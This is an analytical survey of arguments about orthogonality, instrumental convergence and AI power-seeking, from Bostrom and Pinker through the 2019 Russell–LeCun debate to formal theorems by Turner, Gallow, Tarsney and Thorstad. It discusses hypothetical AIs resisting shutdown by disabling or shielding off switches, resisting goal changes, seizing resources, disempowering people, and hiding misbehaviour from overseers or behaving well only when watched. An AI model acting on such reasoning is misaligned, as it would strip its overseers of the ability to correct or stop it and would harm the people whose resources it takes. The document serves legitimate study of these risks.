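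Bostrom's reply allows that this view may be true. He mentions David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. But even if Hume was wrong, an agent might have a desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. To separate intelligence from full rationality, Bostrom borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about his future pains as most people do, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Monday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Yet the man could compare dentists, check their prices and book the Tuesday appointment without making a mistake, which is the kind of skill Bostrom means by intelligence.

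On this definition, intelligence is only skill in finding means, so it isn't surprising that it can serve almost any end. A critic can grant this and ask whether the methods that make systems intelligent also tend to give them decent goals. Thorstad (2026) raises a version of this question in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He discusses Stuart Russell's story of a superintelligent machine that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives every living person tumours to test drugs on them. When Thorstad put the plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, it refused and replied that its goal would be to end suffering, not to create unnecessary harm. He argues that a system trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge would be much less likely than a simple program to take an instruction so literally.

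One refusal in a conversation is weak evidence of how a model would behave, because a model can describe decent behaviour without behaving decently, and a machine that intended to mislead people would give the same answer. Thorstad accepts that a system hoping to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce its plans. His objection works better against a careless use of the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom shows that a brilliant and indifferent machine is possible, but anyone who predicts one still has to explain why training would produce it.

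Tarsney draws a more modest conclusion from the thesis, that developers shouldn't be extremely confident about a system's goals before they release it. Training a system to be very capable does not guarantee that it will value human welfare or any other particular thing. Caplan agrees that AIs are not "automatically nice".

### Agents that want only a little, or several things at once

Bostrom argues that even a machine with a modest goal could have a reason to acquire more resources than its task seems to need. Making exactly 32 paperclips takes some wire and a few minutes, but the machine could never be completely certain that it had succeeded, because it might have miscounted or one clip might be defective. It could use extra resources to check the clips repeatedly, and it would have no reason to stop as long as checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do.

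This reply depends heavily on the assumption that checking again has no drawbacks. Suppose the first inspection leaves a one-in-a-million chance of error. Seizing a factory to inspect the clips again could then add at most 0.000001 to the chance of success, and even the slightest drawback or moral reservation would outweigh that gain. Only an extremely powerful machine might face drawbacks that small.

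Bostrom is more persuasive about goals that are limited in space but have no end date. A superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would always have some further danger to guard against. It could use material from elsewhere to build defences around the planet and computers to work out how best to run it.

An agent may also want several things at once, as people do. Thorstad points out that Bostrom's definition goes from the claim that certain things would be useful for many goals to the claim that many agents will pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Predicting catastrophe requires the even stronger claim that agents would pursue power even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity. Thorstad thinks the usual arguments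 don't establish this.

His bank example has the same structure as the translator's reluctance to defy its operators and is open to the same reply. A scruple that outweighs the contents of one bank might not outweigh a much larger gain. Thorstad recognises that an agent might value some achievable goal so highly that it outweighed the harm of disempowering people. He calls this "rapid swamping" and doubts that developers would produce an agent so badly misaligned.

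Tarsney is one of several writers who have tried to state instrumental convergence mathematically, and he defends it in part. He finds it more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. When the opportunities are smaller, we often can't tell which option would give an agent more power until we know what it wants. A chess robot would gain more from a computer centre than from a fleet of ships, while a machine that wanted to move coal would probably choose the ships. Either would benefit from controlling both.

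## 2014 to 2025: The dispute over evolved dominance

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, the same year Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk made headlines by warning that AI could threaten humanity. Several well-known scientists and writers replied that the fear came from human minds. Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, compared it to religion. He thought technically minded people who had rejected the old superstitions now expected an all-powerful being to come out of a computer lab. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker instead thought that men were imagining machines in their own likeness.

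### Intelligence and the alpha male

Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, says that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means of attaining a goal, and says the goal itself must come from elsewhere. He attributes the goals of despots and serial killers to natural selection, which shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in human brains, and argues that an engineered machine need not have anything similar.

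In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), Pinker compares the fear of a robot uprising to a worry that jet planes, having surpassed eagles at flying, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. He says a designed intelligence could just as easily resemble the shmoos, American comic-strip creatures who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. In a video for Big Think, he cites women as a real example of a highly advanced intelligence that tends not to want to subjugate anyone.

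The joke does support his point, because if some clever people have no craving to dominate, cleverness alone doesn't produce it. But the women he has in mind also feel guilt and pity, and they take care not to get hurt. A machine that never acquired a craving to dominate might also lack pity.

In "Don't Fear the Terminator," a 2019 Scientific American article, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at Facebook, argue that people link intelligence with dominance because the two went together among our primate ancestors. They think we might not have made the link if we had evolved from elephants. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans are mostly solitary, and although males occasionally fight over females,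 the females do not fight. Zador and LeCun conclude that the urge to dominate is more closely tied to testosterone than to intelligence.

A few observations of two species can't establish much about hormones, but they are better evidence about intelligence, since no one thinks male elephants fight because they are more intelligent than females.

Pinker's essays and the article share an argument that goes roughly like this:

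1. Intelligence is skill in reaching goals, and does not supply the goals.
2. Humans have urges to survive and to dominate because natural selection favoured ancestors who had them.
3. AI systems have not been through natural selection.
4. An AI system will therefore have such urges only if its developers put them there.
5. Developers have no reason to do so, and they can build in safeguards against accidents.
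6. An intelligent AI system will therefore not try to preserve itself at our expense or to rule us.

The first premise is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, although he drew a far more worrying conclusion from it. The two sides disagree about whether a machine without urges would have any reason to protect itself. The argument rules out a survival instinct, but its conclusion also rules out self-preservation as an instrumental goal, which the premises don't cover.

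### Russell's coffee robot

Stuart Russell had already made this objection in an interview with Vanity Fair. He called LeCun's view that machines would have no self-preservation instinct "simply and mathematically false", because a robot told to fetch the coffee can't fetch it if it's dead. When LeCun posted the new article on Facebook, he, Russell, Zador, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and several others argued in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces what they wrote.

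Russell modeled his case as a Markov decision process, in which an agent chooses actions, each action leads to new situations with certain probabilities, and some situations bring a reward. His robot gets a reward only for fetching the coffee. A human might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human has a one in a thousand chance of intervening. Leaving the human alone is then worth 0.999 to the robot and pressing the button is worth 1, so the best plan includes pressing it. The same would be true if the chance were one in a billion. Russell pointed out that he had not given the robot hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

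LeCun insisted that he understood this, but he thought it mattered only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and "ridiculously stupid" enough to give them objectives without safeguards. This differs from the claim in his article that a machine would have no survival instinct because it never evolved one. On Facebook, he accepted that the coffee robot could acquire a reason to survive and argued that people could easily keep that reason under control.

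Some of his points are sensible. He noted that the robot has a reason to survive only until it delivers the coffee, after which anyone can turn it off. He also proposed adding penalties for bad behaviour to the robot's objective. In Russell's example, a penalty of only 0.002 for harming the human would make the robot leave the button alone, and designers could make it far larger. Francesca Rossi, another participant, said that a robot should understand that coffee is not worth a human life.

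Penalties work less well for harms that nobody thought to list. Zador unintentionally gave an example when he argued that killing people would rarely be the robot's best plan. People might retaliate, he said, and a robot powerful enough to ignore that danger would have plenty of alternatives, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Such a robot would harm no one, so it would incur no penalty for harm. Russell replied that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. Zador was right that murder is an odd solution and that people think of it quickly because of their own history, but his alternative would still leave people unable to correct the robot.

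LeCun compared leaving out the safeguards to building a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would be so stupid. He then mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that Facebook's system was powerful because it reached billions of people, and that its owners had given it the wrong objective. LeCun found this unremarkable because the company had noticed the bad effects and changed the objective, as he would expect people to do with any new technology. He gave the examples of early jetliners, which lost wings, and early cars, which had no seat belts.

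Both men were right about Facebook. Intelligent people did choose a bad objective, and they were able to replace it because the software didn't resist. It is harder to say whether people could do the same with a much more capable system because, as Omohundro had argued, an agent pursuing a goal has a reason to stop people from changing it. Bengio similarly suggested that future systems might foil our attempts to set their objectives. LeCun answered that equally powerful AI systems could set them for us. He meant a well-known method in which one neural network produces images and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones, so that the first has to improve. Bengio, who had worked on such methods, replied that networks that judge other networks tend to be biased, and that optimising against a fixed judge does not work.

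As a last line of defence, LeCun proposed a machine built only to neutralise the dangerous one. He claimed that it would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. "Always" is too strong, and chess offers a partial counterexample. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, could only play chess. AlphaZero learned both chess and Go by the same general method, and it played chess far better than Deep Blue. The comparison isn't a fair test of LeCun's claim, though, because AlphaZero was a much later program.

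LeCun's more interesting objection was that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones. If they were strong, he asked, why don't orangutans try to dominate each other? Perhaps a solitary animal that eats fruit has little to gain from dominance. Humans are a better test because they can plan years ahead. Many spend much of their waking lives earning money, which they want almost entirely for what it buys.

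He also pointed out that hardly any AI system in 2019 was autonomous. Developers trained a system in advance, and it then carried out its task without using the objective, so it could not devise a new strategy for reaching it. This was a reasonable description of the systems of the time, but Russell's argument is about systems that do plan, and he was asking what would happen if developers kept building machines to pursue a fixed objective and the machines became better at it.

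Bengio suggested that Zador and LeCun would accept a 99.9 per cent chance of getting the objectives right, while Russell would not risk human existence on the remaining 0.1 per cent. Bengio made up the figure to illustrate the disagreement, which had narrowed by then, and nobody in the thread was arguing that a machine needs testosterone to be dangerous.

### Pinker's reply about stupidity

Pinker had reached the same conclusion a year before LeCun. In Popular Science, he considers a machine that is told to maintain the water level behind a dam and floods a town to do it. He calls such stories self-refuting because they assume engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. They also assume an AI that can rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what people mean. In his view, interpreting a speaker's intentions and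 balancing conflicting goals are part of intelligence, so engineers could hardly forget to include them.

This argument works against a machine that takes every instruction literally because it can't do better. A system clever enough to rewire brains would know that the people who built the dam didn't want the town to drown. But Pinker also says that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Intelligence lets a system understand what people want, but by his own account it doesn't supply the goal of acting on that understanding. The coffee robot could predict exactly how upset its owner would be and press the button anyway, because nothing in its objective refers to the owner.

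Pinker's point about engineers holds up better, since they do test their products and try to train AI systems to do what people mean. In 2015 he thought they would have plenty of time, because progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow" and humans would be "wielding the screwdriver at every stage". Three years later he wrote that each program was an idiot savant with little ability to leap to problems it wasn't set up to solve. Language models no longer fit that description. Engineers may still succeed, but they have less time than he expected.

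### Competition between AI systems

Russell did not dispute the premise that AI systems have not been through natural selection. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that it will stop being true. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, uses three conditions for natural selection from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later individuals must tend to resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions do not require genes or sex. He thinks AI meets all three because different companies build different systems, developers base new versions on old ones, and customers adopt some systems more than others.

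He then asks which systems would spread. If some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, and others tell theirs not to get caught breaking it, the second group will have more options, so it will do at least as well in most situations and better in a few. Similarly, if one AI system is easy to deactivate and a business has come to rely on another for its daily operations, people will switch off the first more readily. The second is then more likely to remain and serve as a model for later systems, even if neither system wants to survive.

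Hendrycks calls such behaviour selfish, but says he doesn't mean conscious selfish intent. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an ant climb a blade of grass so that a grazing animal will eat them both. Male lions kill cubs that other males fathered, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner, though neither the fluke nor the lion knows anything about its genes. Hendrycks also applies the word to an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone without a job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, applies it to an AI that helps people build cleverer but less intelligible AIs.

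This definition would make a combine harvester selfish towards farm labourers, so showing that competition favours "selfish" AI doesn't show that it favours machines that desire power for its own sake. The coffee robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. But if people or machines kept copying whichever agents were hardest to get rid of, selection might eventually produce agents that preserve themselves whatever their task is. That would be more serious, and much more like an animal's instinct.

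The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but say that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have far more puppies than others. Most breeds have become meek because people kill dogs that attack them or keep those dogs from breeding. Blind selection, in which no one is choosing, produces ruthless animals, whereas the results of selective breeding depend on what the breeders want.

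They judge domestication by who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems easily meet the test, because people decide which ones to develop, copy and release. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 outcompeting other models in the wild. But a domesticated system can still be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

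Hendrycks mentions in an appendix that biologists attach little theoretical importance to the difference between natural and artificial selection. Boudry and Friederich agree that it matters little when deciding whether selection is taking place, but they think it matters enormously for predicting what selection will produce. They are clearly right about prediction, since wolves and spaniels came from the same ancestors, wolves through natural selection and spaniels through breeding.

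A simple calculation illustrates what remains in dispute. Suppose that agents willing to break the law are slightly more profitable, so companies make 10 per cent more copies of them than of law-abiding agents in each generation. If they start with 1 per cent of the market, they will have more than half of it after 49 generations. Now suppose that people inspect every generation and discard the law-breakers they find. If people find 20 per cent of them, the law-breakers die out, because 1.1 × 0.8 is 0.88. If people find 5 per cent, the law-breakers still take over, but in about twice the time. Their share shrinks only if people find more than about 9 per cent of them in each generation.

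Hendrycks expects competition to weaken the inspections, because companies will stop checking an AI's work after months without an error, and rivals who check less will move faster. He adds that developers have already replaced programs whose explicit rules people could read with neural networks they barely understand. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete on their safety records because passengers care about safety, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped to bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy under strict regulation. They compare the use of poorly understood neural networks to breeding, which people managed for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, though they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

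The airline comparison is only partly reassuring, because everyone hears about a plane crash, but a customer who never discovers that an AI misled him won't complain. Hendrycks notes that a system can spread by appearing useful as well as by being useful. Boudry and Friederich object that the idea of an AI hiding its selfishness from the people selecting it assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. They also doubt that selfishness could build up gradually over many generations without the designers noticing and responding. But concealment can begin without any intent to deceive. A breeder who got rid of every dog that growled might be left with some that bite without growling.

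Both sides agree that if AI systems copied themselves without any human control and competed for computing time and money, blind selection could make them seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich call this loss of control "going feral". Even then, very intelligent machines might prefer to design their successors themselves, in which case selection would not be blind.

In *The Selfish Machine*, a version for general readers, Boudry (2025) warns that cattle and pigs still resist slaughter after thousands of years of domestication. He suggests that AI developers should aim for something more like the cow in Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, which recommends cuts of its own body to the diners, and that an AI should not have even a hint of an instinct for self-preservation.

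### A reason to survive without an instinct

If Russell is right, removing the instinct for dominance would not be enough to make an AI safe. Boudry and Friederich recognise this and say that instrumental convergence is outside the scope of their paper. Boudry has since written that talk of AI "goals" is misleading, and promised to explain why in another essay.

The companion website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* responds to the objection that AI will lack the selfish and greedy drives of an evolved creature. It accepts this but argues that an AI without those drives would still have to do the work of staying in operation and gathering resources, and that "the danger arises from the work, not from the reason the work is done."

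But an AI's motive affects how far it will go. A robot that avoids a truck so that it can deliver coffee threatens nobody, and it needs very little energy to cross the street. A conqueror who enjoys conquest will look for another country after taking the first. The robot would take what people need only if its goal were large or open-ended, it could gain more by taking than by asking, and it didn't care enough about the people it took from. None of these conditions requires evolved aggression, but developers may be able to prevent some of them.

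Pinker, Zador and LeCun therefore have a good answer to the films. A machine without an evolutionary history like ours would not inherit anger or a wish to rule, and intelligence would not create them. Hostile aggression would need another source, such as selection among feral machines or the human writing on which developers train language models. But Russell's example refutes the further claim that a machine without such passions would have no motive to harm anyone, because instrumental aggression requires only a goal and an obstacle to it.

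His example doesn't show how often a real system would be in the robot's position. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, TurnTrout complains that nobody in the 2019 exchange saw that they should have been discussing this. They needed to ask how likely it is, given what we believe about the objectives a machine might have, that seeking power would be its best plan or that training would teach it to seek power.

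## 2015 to 2026: Attempts to prove that agents seek power

TurnTrout is the online name of Alexander Turner, a computer scientist who set out to answer that question with mathematics. Omohundro and Bostrom had made their case in prose, with examples such as the chess robot. A sceptic could reply that they had picked the examples to suit the conclusion, so a proof would have to cover many goals at once.

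### Taking what it doesn't care about

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, announced an early attempt in November 2015 (*New paper*, 2015). *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes a universe divided into regions. At each step, an agent acts in every region and divides its resources among them. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. When the agent stops, it scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores. People live in one region, and the agent is indifferent to that region, which means it gives every possible state there the same score.

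Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that such an agent won't leave the people alone if two conditions hold. First, the region must contain resources that the agent can collect without permanent loss, as solar panels eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them. Second, those resources must let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them. Under these conditions, every optimal strategy takes something from the region.

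Caring a little about the people in a region wouldn't necessarily protect them. Suppose the region's resources would raise the agent's score elsewhere by 5, while the difference between the region's best and worst states changes its score by only 2. The agent would still take the resources. It would trade with people if trade brought in more than force, but only while that was true. The plentiful sunlight in the asteroid belt wouldn't protect people either, because an agent can collect that and the Earth's as well. It would leave the Earth alone only if taking the Earth's resources lowered its score overall.

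Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their theorems will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro convincing. The results depend mostly on the assumptions. Their agent knows what every action will lead to, which no real system does. It also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model has no natural way to represent someone switching the agent off.

### Turner's definition of power

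Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) focused on shutdown in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2021. They mention that Pinker, LeCun and Zador suspect people who fear power-seeking machines are projecting human traits onto them. They asked whether an agent without those traits would still seek power.

Like Russell, Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process, but they don't specify a single reward function. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to every state the agent can be in, and a policy specifies what the agent does in each state. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy would earn more reward. Turner and colleagues keep the states fixed and vary the reward function, so they can ask which actions are optimal for many goals and which for only a few.

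The answer also depends on the agent's patience, represented by a discount rate, γ. If γ is 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay, and if γ is 0, only the next state counts. As γ approaches 1, the agent cares almost entirely about its long-run average reward, and therefore about where it ends up.

Some philosophers describe power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and colleagues turn this into a formula for the power of a state s:

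POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions, of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward an agent starting from s could earn under a given reward function, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. They subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. An agent in a high-power state could do well on average across these goals.

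Suppose, for example, that an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a corridor, from which it can settle permanently in a library, a garden or a kitchen. We draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and assume that the agent cares only about where it ends up. Each of the four final states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is optimal in three cases out of four.

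The same would be true of any continuous distribution, because ties would almost never occur. Each state's power, however, depends on the distribution. With evenly spread rewards, the off state's power is 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the corridor's is 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. The chance that staying on is optimal is also 3/4, but this match is a coincidence of this distribution.

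Like the coffee robot, this agent has no wish to live. But it must give some weight to future rewards. An agent with a γ of 0 would compare the reward for being off with the reward for standing in the corridor, and would be equally likely to choose either.

### What "most" means

Turner and colleagues' proof works by swapping rewards between states, so it doesn't have to assume that all goals are equally likely. This matters because nobody knows how the goals of future machines will be distributed. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 9 for being off, 5 for the library, 3 for the garden and 1 for the kitchen. It should switch itself off. If we swap the rewards for being off and for the library, it should go to the library instead. A swap with the garden or the kitchen would likewise make that room or garden the best choice. The four rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and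 being off has the highest reward in only 6 of them. The count is the same for any four different numbers.

The general theorem compares two actions by the futures they leave open. Suppose the futures available after action A include a copy, with the states relabelled, of all those available after action B, and the agent has no other route to any of them. Then, for any reward function, A is optimal for at least as many of its rearrangements as B is.

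When Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open, they mean most rearrangements of a given reward function, with each counted once. They note that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, which the count doesn't reflect. The theorem guarantees only that at least as many rearrangements favour the action with more options as favour the alternative. The figure of three in four comes from the example of the corridor and its three rooms.

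They apply a related theorem, for agents that maximise their long-run average reward, to Pac-Man. In one position, going left would run the player into a ghost and end the game, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible situations. Most reward functions make it optimal not to go left, even though most of them don't resemble the game's real scoring.

The tendency to seek power has exceptions. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one route has a power of 3/4 and another a power of 2/3, yet the more powerful route is the better choice in only one case out of three, because it is a detour for most goals. Keeping options open can also make an agent careful. A robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase straight away, because it couldn't put the vase back together.

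### Why a trained system is not a random draw

Developers choose a machine's rewards deliberately rather than by shuffling them. Suppose a company trains a household robot by rewarding it for leaving the kitchen clean and penalising it for leaving the kitchen flooded. The proof gives equal weight to an arrangement that swaps the two, though no company would use it. If the company also rewarded the robot for switching off when asked, it would be choosing one of the less common arrangements on purpose.

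Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify a good reward, but think that one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. They also say that trained systems rarely behave optimally, that in most real tasks the agent sees only part of the situation, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent machine would seek power. They conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power would mean taking it from anyone else.

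Trained systems can end up with goals that their developers didn't intend, but these goals aren't random. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It also acquired the goal of collecting keys, and when they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Shuffling rewards would hardly ever produce this goal, but training did because picking up a key was usually a step towards opening a chest in the training environments.

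Bad goals are therefore likely to be close to the intended ones, which is only partly reassuring. A coffee-making robot with a slightly wrong goal might make too much coffee, but a slightly wrong goal for a system that runs a company could still require a great deal of money and influence.

### What survives when desires are random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are drawn at random, and finds that this supports less than Bostrom claimed. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number to every way the world might turn out, and asks what she would choose. His bar for convergence is low, since in a choice between n acts, Sia's chance of picking a particular act only has to be better than 1 in n.

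Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her present desires, and acts that give her more choices later.

The bias against chance is the least obvious. Suppose Sia can have outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D. The coin toss is worth the average of C and D, so its value is seldom very high or very low, and it has to be high to beat both A and B. If we draw all four values uniformly between 0 and 1, Sia picks the coin toss with a probability of 7/24, or about 29 per cent, whereas an unbiased choice would give it a probability of a third.

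The bias towards preserving desires agrees with Omohundro's example of the agent that loves books, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow's list does not include survival, self-improvement, better technology or resources. Leaving out survival is consistent with the three-in-four result, because survival has an advantage only when it brings further choices. If Sia's only choice is whether to live, and everything afterwards is already settled either way, random desires are as likely to favour living as dying. The agent in the corridor is more likely to stay on because it has three rooms to choose from. With only one room, it would be just as likely to switch itself off.

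Acquiring resources can even interfere with an agent's goal. If Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire resources or improve her mind would delay her.

Gallow also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people have told him that such pursuits would have far smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence. He replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small is assuming something about its desires. This is only partly right. The risk of failure is also a drawback, and it falls as ability rises, whatever the agent wants.

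Gallow argues that the biases at best weakly support the conclusion that a superintelligent machine would probably cause a catastrophe. He thinks that finding out how dangerous such machines would be requires less speculation and more empirical work.

### Whether power predicts a choice

Tarsney also studies what he calls a "random agent", but he is more sympathetic to the thesis. He draws the agent's goals at random, without favouring any outcome in advance or ruling out any goal, and each agent has at least some preferences. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of odds between outcomes, it can bring about.

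If one position allows everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. Tarsney uses this to defend the claim about survival. A living agent has at least as much power as a dead one, because it could also do nothing forever, which is the dead agent's only option. If a position extends the agent's reach in every direction, as extra money or energy might, a random agent is practically certain to prefer it and would take at least a small risk to get it.

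Real choices are rarely clear-cut, because gaining one option usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof holds whenever there are more than two possible outcomes.

An agent can press one of two buttons to influence which of four outcomes happens. The veto button lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The favourite button lets it pick one outcome, which then has a 1/2 chance of happening, while each of the others has a 1/6 chance. An agent that is easy to please values three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. It should press the veto button, which is worth 1 to it, while the favourite button is worth 5/6. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, so it should press the favourite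 button, which is worth 1/2 to it, while the veto button is worth 1/3. We can't say which button gives more power, in a sense that predicts behaviour, until we know something about the agent's goals.

This problem doesn't arise with near-absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome would have no use for either button. Tarsney therefore finds the thesis more useful for a single system that might take control of everything than for one system among many, whose rivals could punish it for trying.

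An agent might also dislike seizing power, apart from any consequences. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we should think this dislike no more likely than a liking for power. That seems fair for a random agent but less so for a real one, since developers have good reason to train it to dislike seizing power and little reason to do the opposite.

Having power also doesn't always mean that someone else has less. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza, each willing to accept any toppings another suggests. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza. They would have to compete for that power only if they wanted different toppings and refused to give way.

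### Thorstad's three claims

Thorstad first took on the theorems in a working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. In June 2026 he set out three claims that people often run together under the name of instrumental convergence:

- Goal Realization: power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

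Nate Sharadin doubts that Bostrom's argument establishes even Goal Realization in any worrying form. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, he says the argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and he questions whether the existing accounts can support it. Thorstad concentrates on the later steps. His bank example concerns the step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit, since the money would be useful to him but he still wouldn't rob the bank. The step to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is larger. Most people want to be paid, few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control of the human race. Thorstad thinks so few try partly because most of us find ruling the world unappealing, not just because we expect to fail.

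He has three objections to Turner's argument. The simplest is that an agent can seek power in Turner's sense without disempowering people. Turner counts an agent as seeking power when it puts itself in a better position to achieve goals, and an agent that wanted to save the whales would do that too. To show that an agent would disempower people, one has to say something about what it wants.

Thorstad next objects to the counting. He replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave, and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If a nine-state Dreamland replaces the off state in the corridor example, there are twelve possible endings, and the agent now enters Dreamland in three cases out of four.

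If Turner's defenders accept this result, developers have an easy way to make a machine harmless. They could reply that a sensible agent would see all nine dream states as much the same, but then they can no longer argue from the number of states, which was the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown.

A better argument would not rely on counting states. A robot that wants to fetch coffee gains nothing from Dreamland, whether there are nine ways of counting sheep there or only one. It avoids both Dreamland and being switched off because it can't get coffee in either case. Russell's argument therefore doesn't depend on the number of states. But it covers only agents that want something they can't get once they are switched off, and it can't be used to work out what share of possible agents that is.

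Thorstad's last objection is that we can learn little about how an agent will behave from the other ways its values could be arranged. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swap the numbers, we get a man who thinks robbery is mildly good and helping is terrible. Thorstad doesn't think he could easily have been that man. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of arrangements that favour crime, but hardly affects what he is likely to do.

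A man whose preferences were swapped would dislike the act of helping an old lady, whether or not he needed her money. Drawing goals truly at random would produce spiteful machines as well as indifferent ones, so the theorems are a poor guide to which kind of aggression to expect.

### Moral knowledge and moral motives

If goals aren't random, it matters what makes them good or bad. Thorstad bases his hopes on language models' moral understanding. He asked GPT-4o about the keys and chests as well as the tumours. It answered that hoarding keys would be counterproductive, since the game gives points for opening chests.

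This is good evidence that the model knows what the game is for, but an agent can know that something is wrong and do it anyway. To show that a model has decent motives as well as moral knowledge, researchers would have to see it give something up. GPT-4o wasn't playing the game, so it had nothing to gain by hoarding keys.

Thorstad could reply that knowledge and motive are more closely linked in a language model than in a pickpocket. Post-training rewards replies that people approve of. A model that has already learned from its training text how a decent person behaves may need only a small adjustment to behave that way itself, and may then do so in situations its developers never thought of. This is plausible, and a better argument than the conversation about keys. But the same text also describes people who behave well only while someone is watching, and a model that had learned to imitate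 them could earn the same approval during training. Better evidence would come from how the model behaves when it has a hard task, the means to cheat and no obvious supervision.

### The defenders' best reply

Defenders of instrumental convergence can make their case without claiming that an AI's goals are random. They can start from the fact that companies want to sell systems that finish long, difficult jobs despite obstacles. Training for that makes a system's goals less random, but it favours goals for which staying on and having resources are useful. If training missed the intended goals, the system would end up with goals close to these. Nor would the system have to want power for its own sake in order to seek it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares showed that it would be enough for the system to care less about people than about what it could gain by taking their resources.

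They can also say that sceptics ask for too much. Thorstad wants an argument that a wide range of agents would disempower humanity, but one such agent would be enough if it had the chance. Tarsney writes that even a 50/50 chance of power-seeking tendencies in the first superintelligent agent "would be more than enough to worry about".

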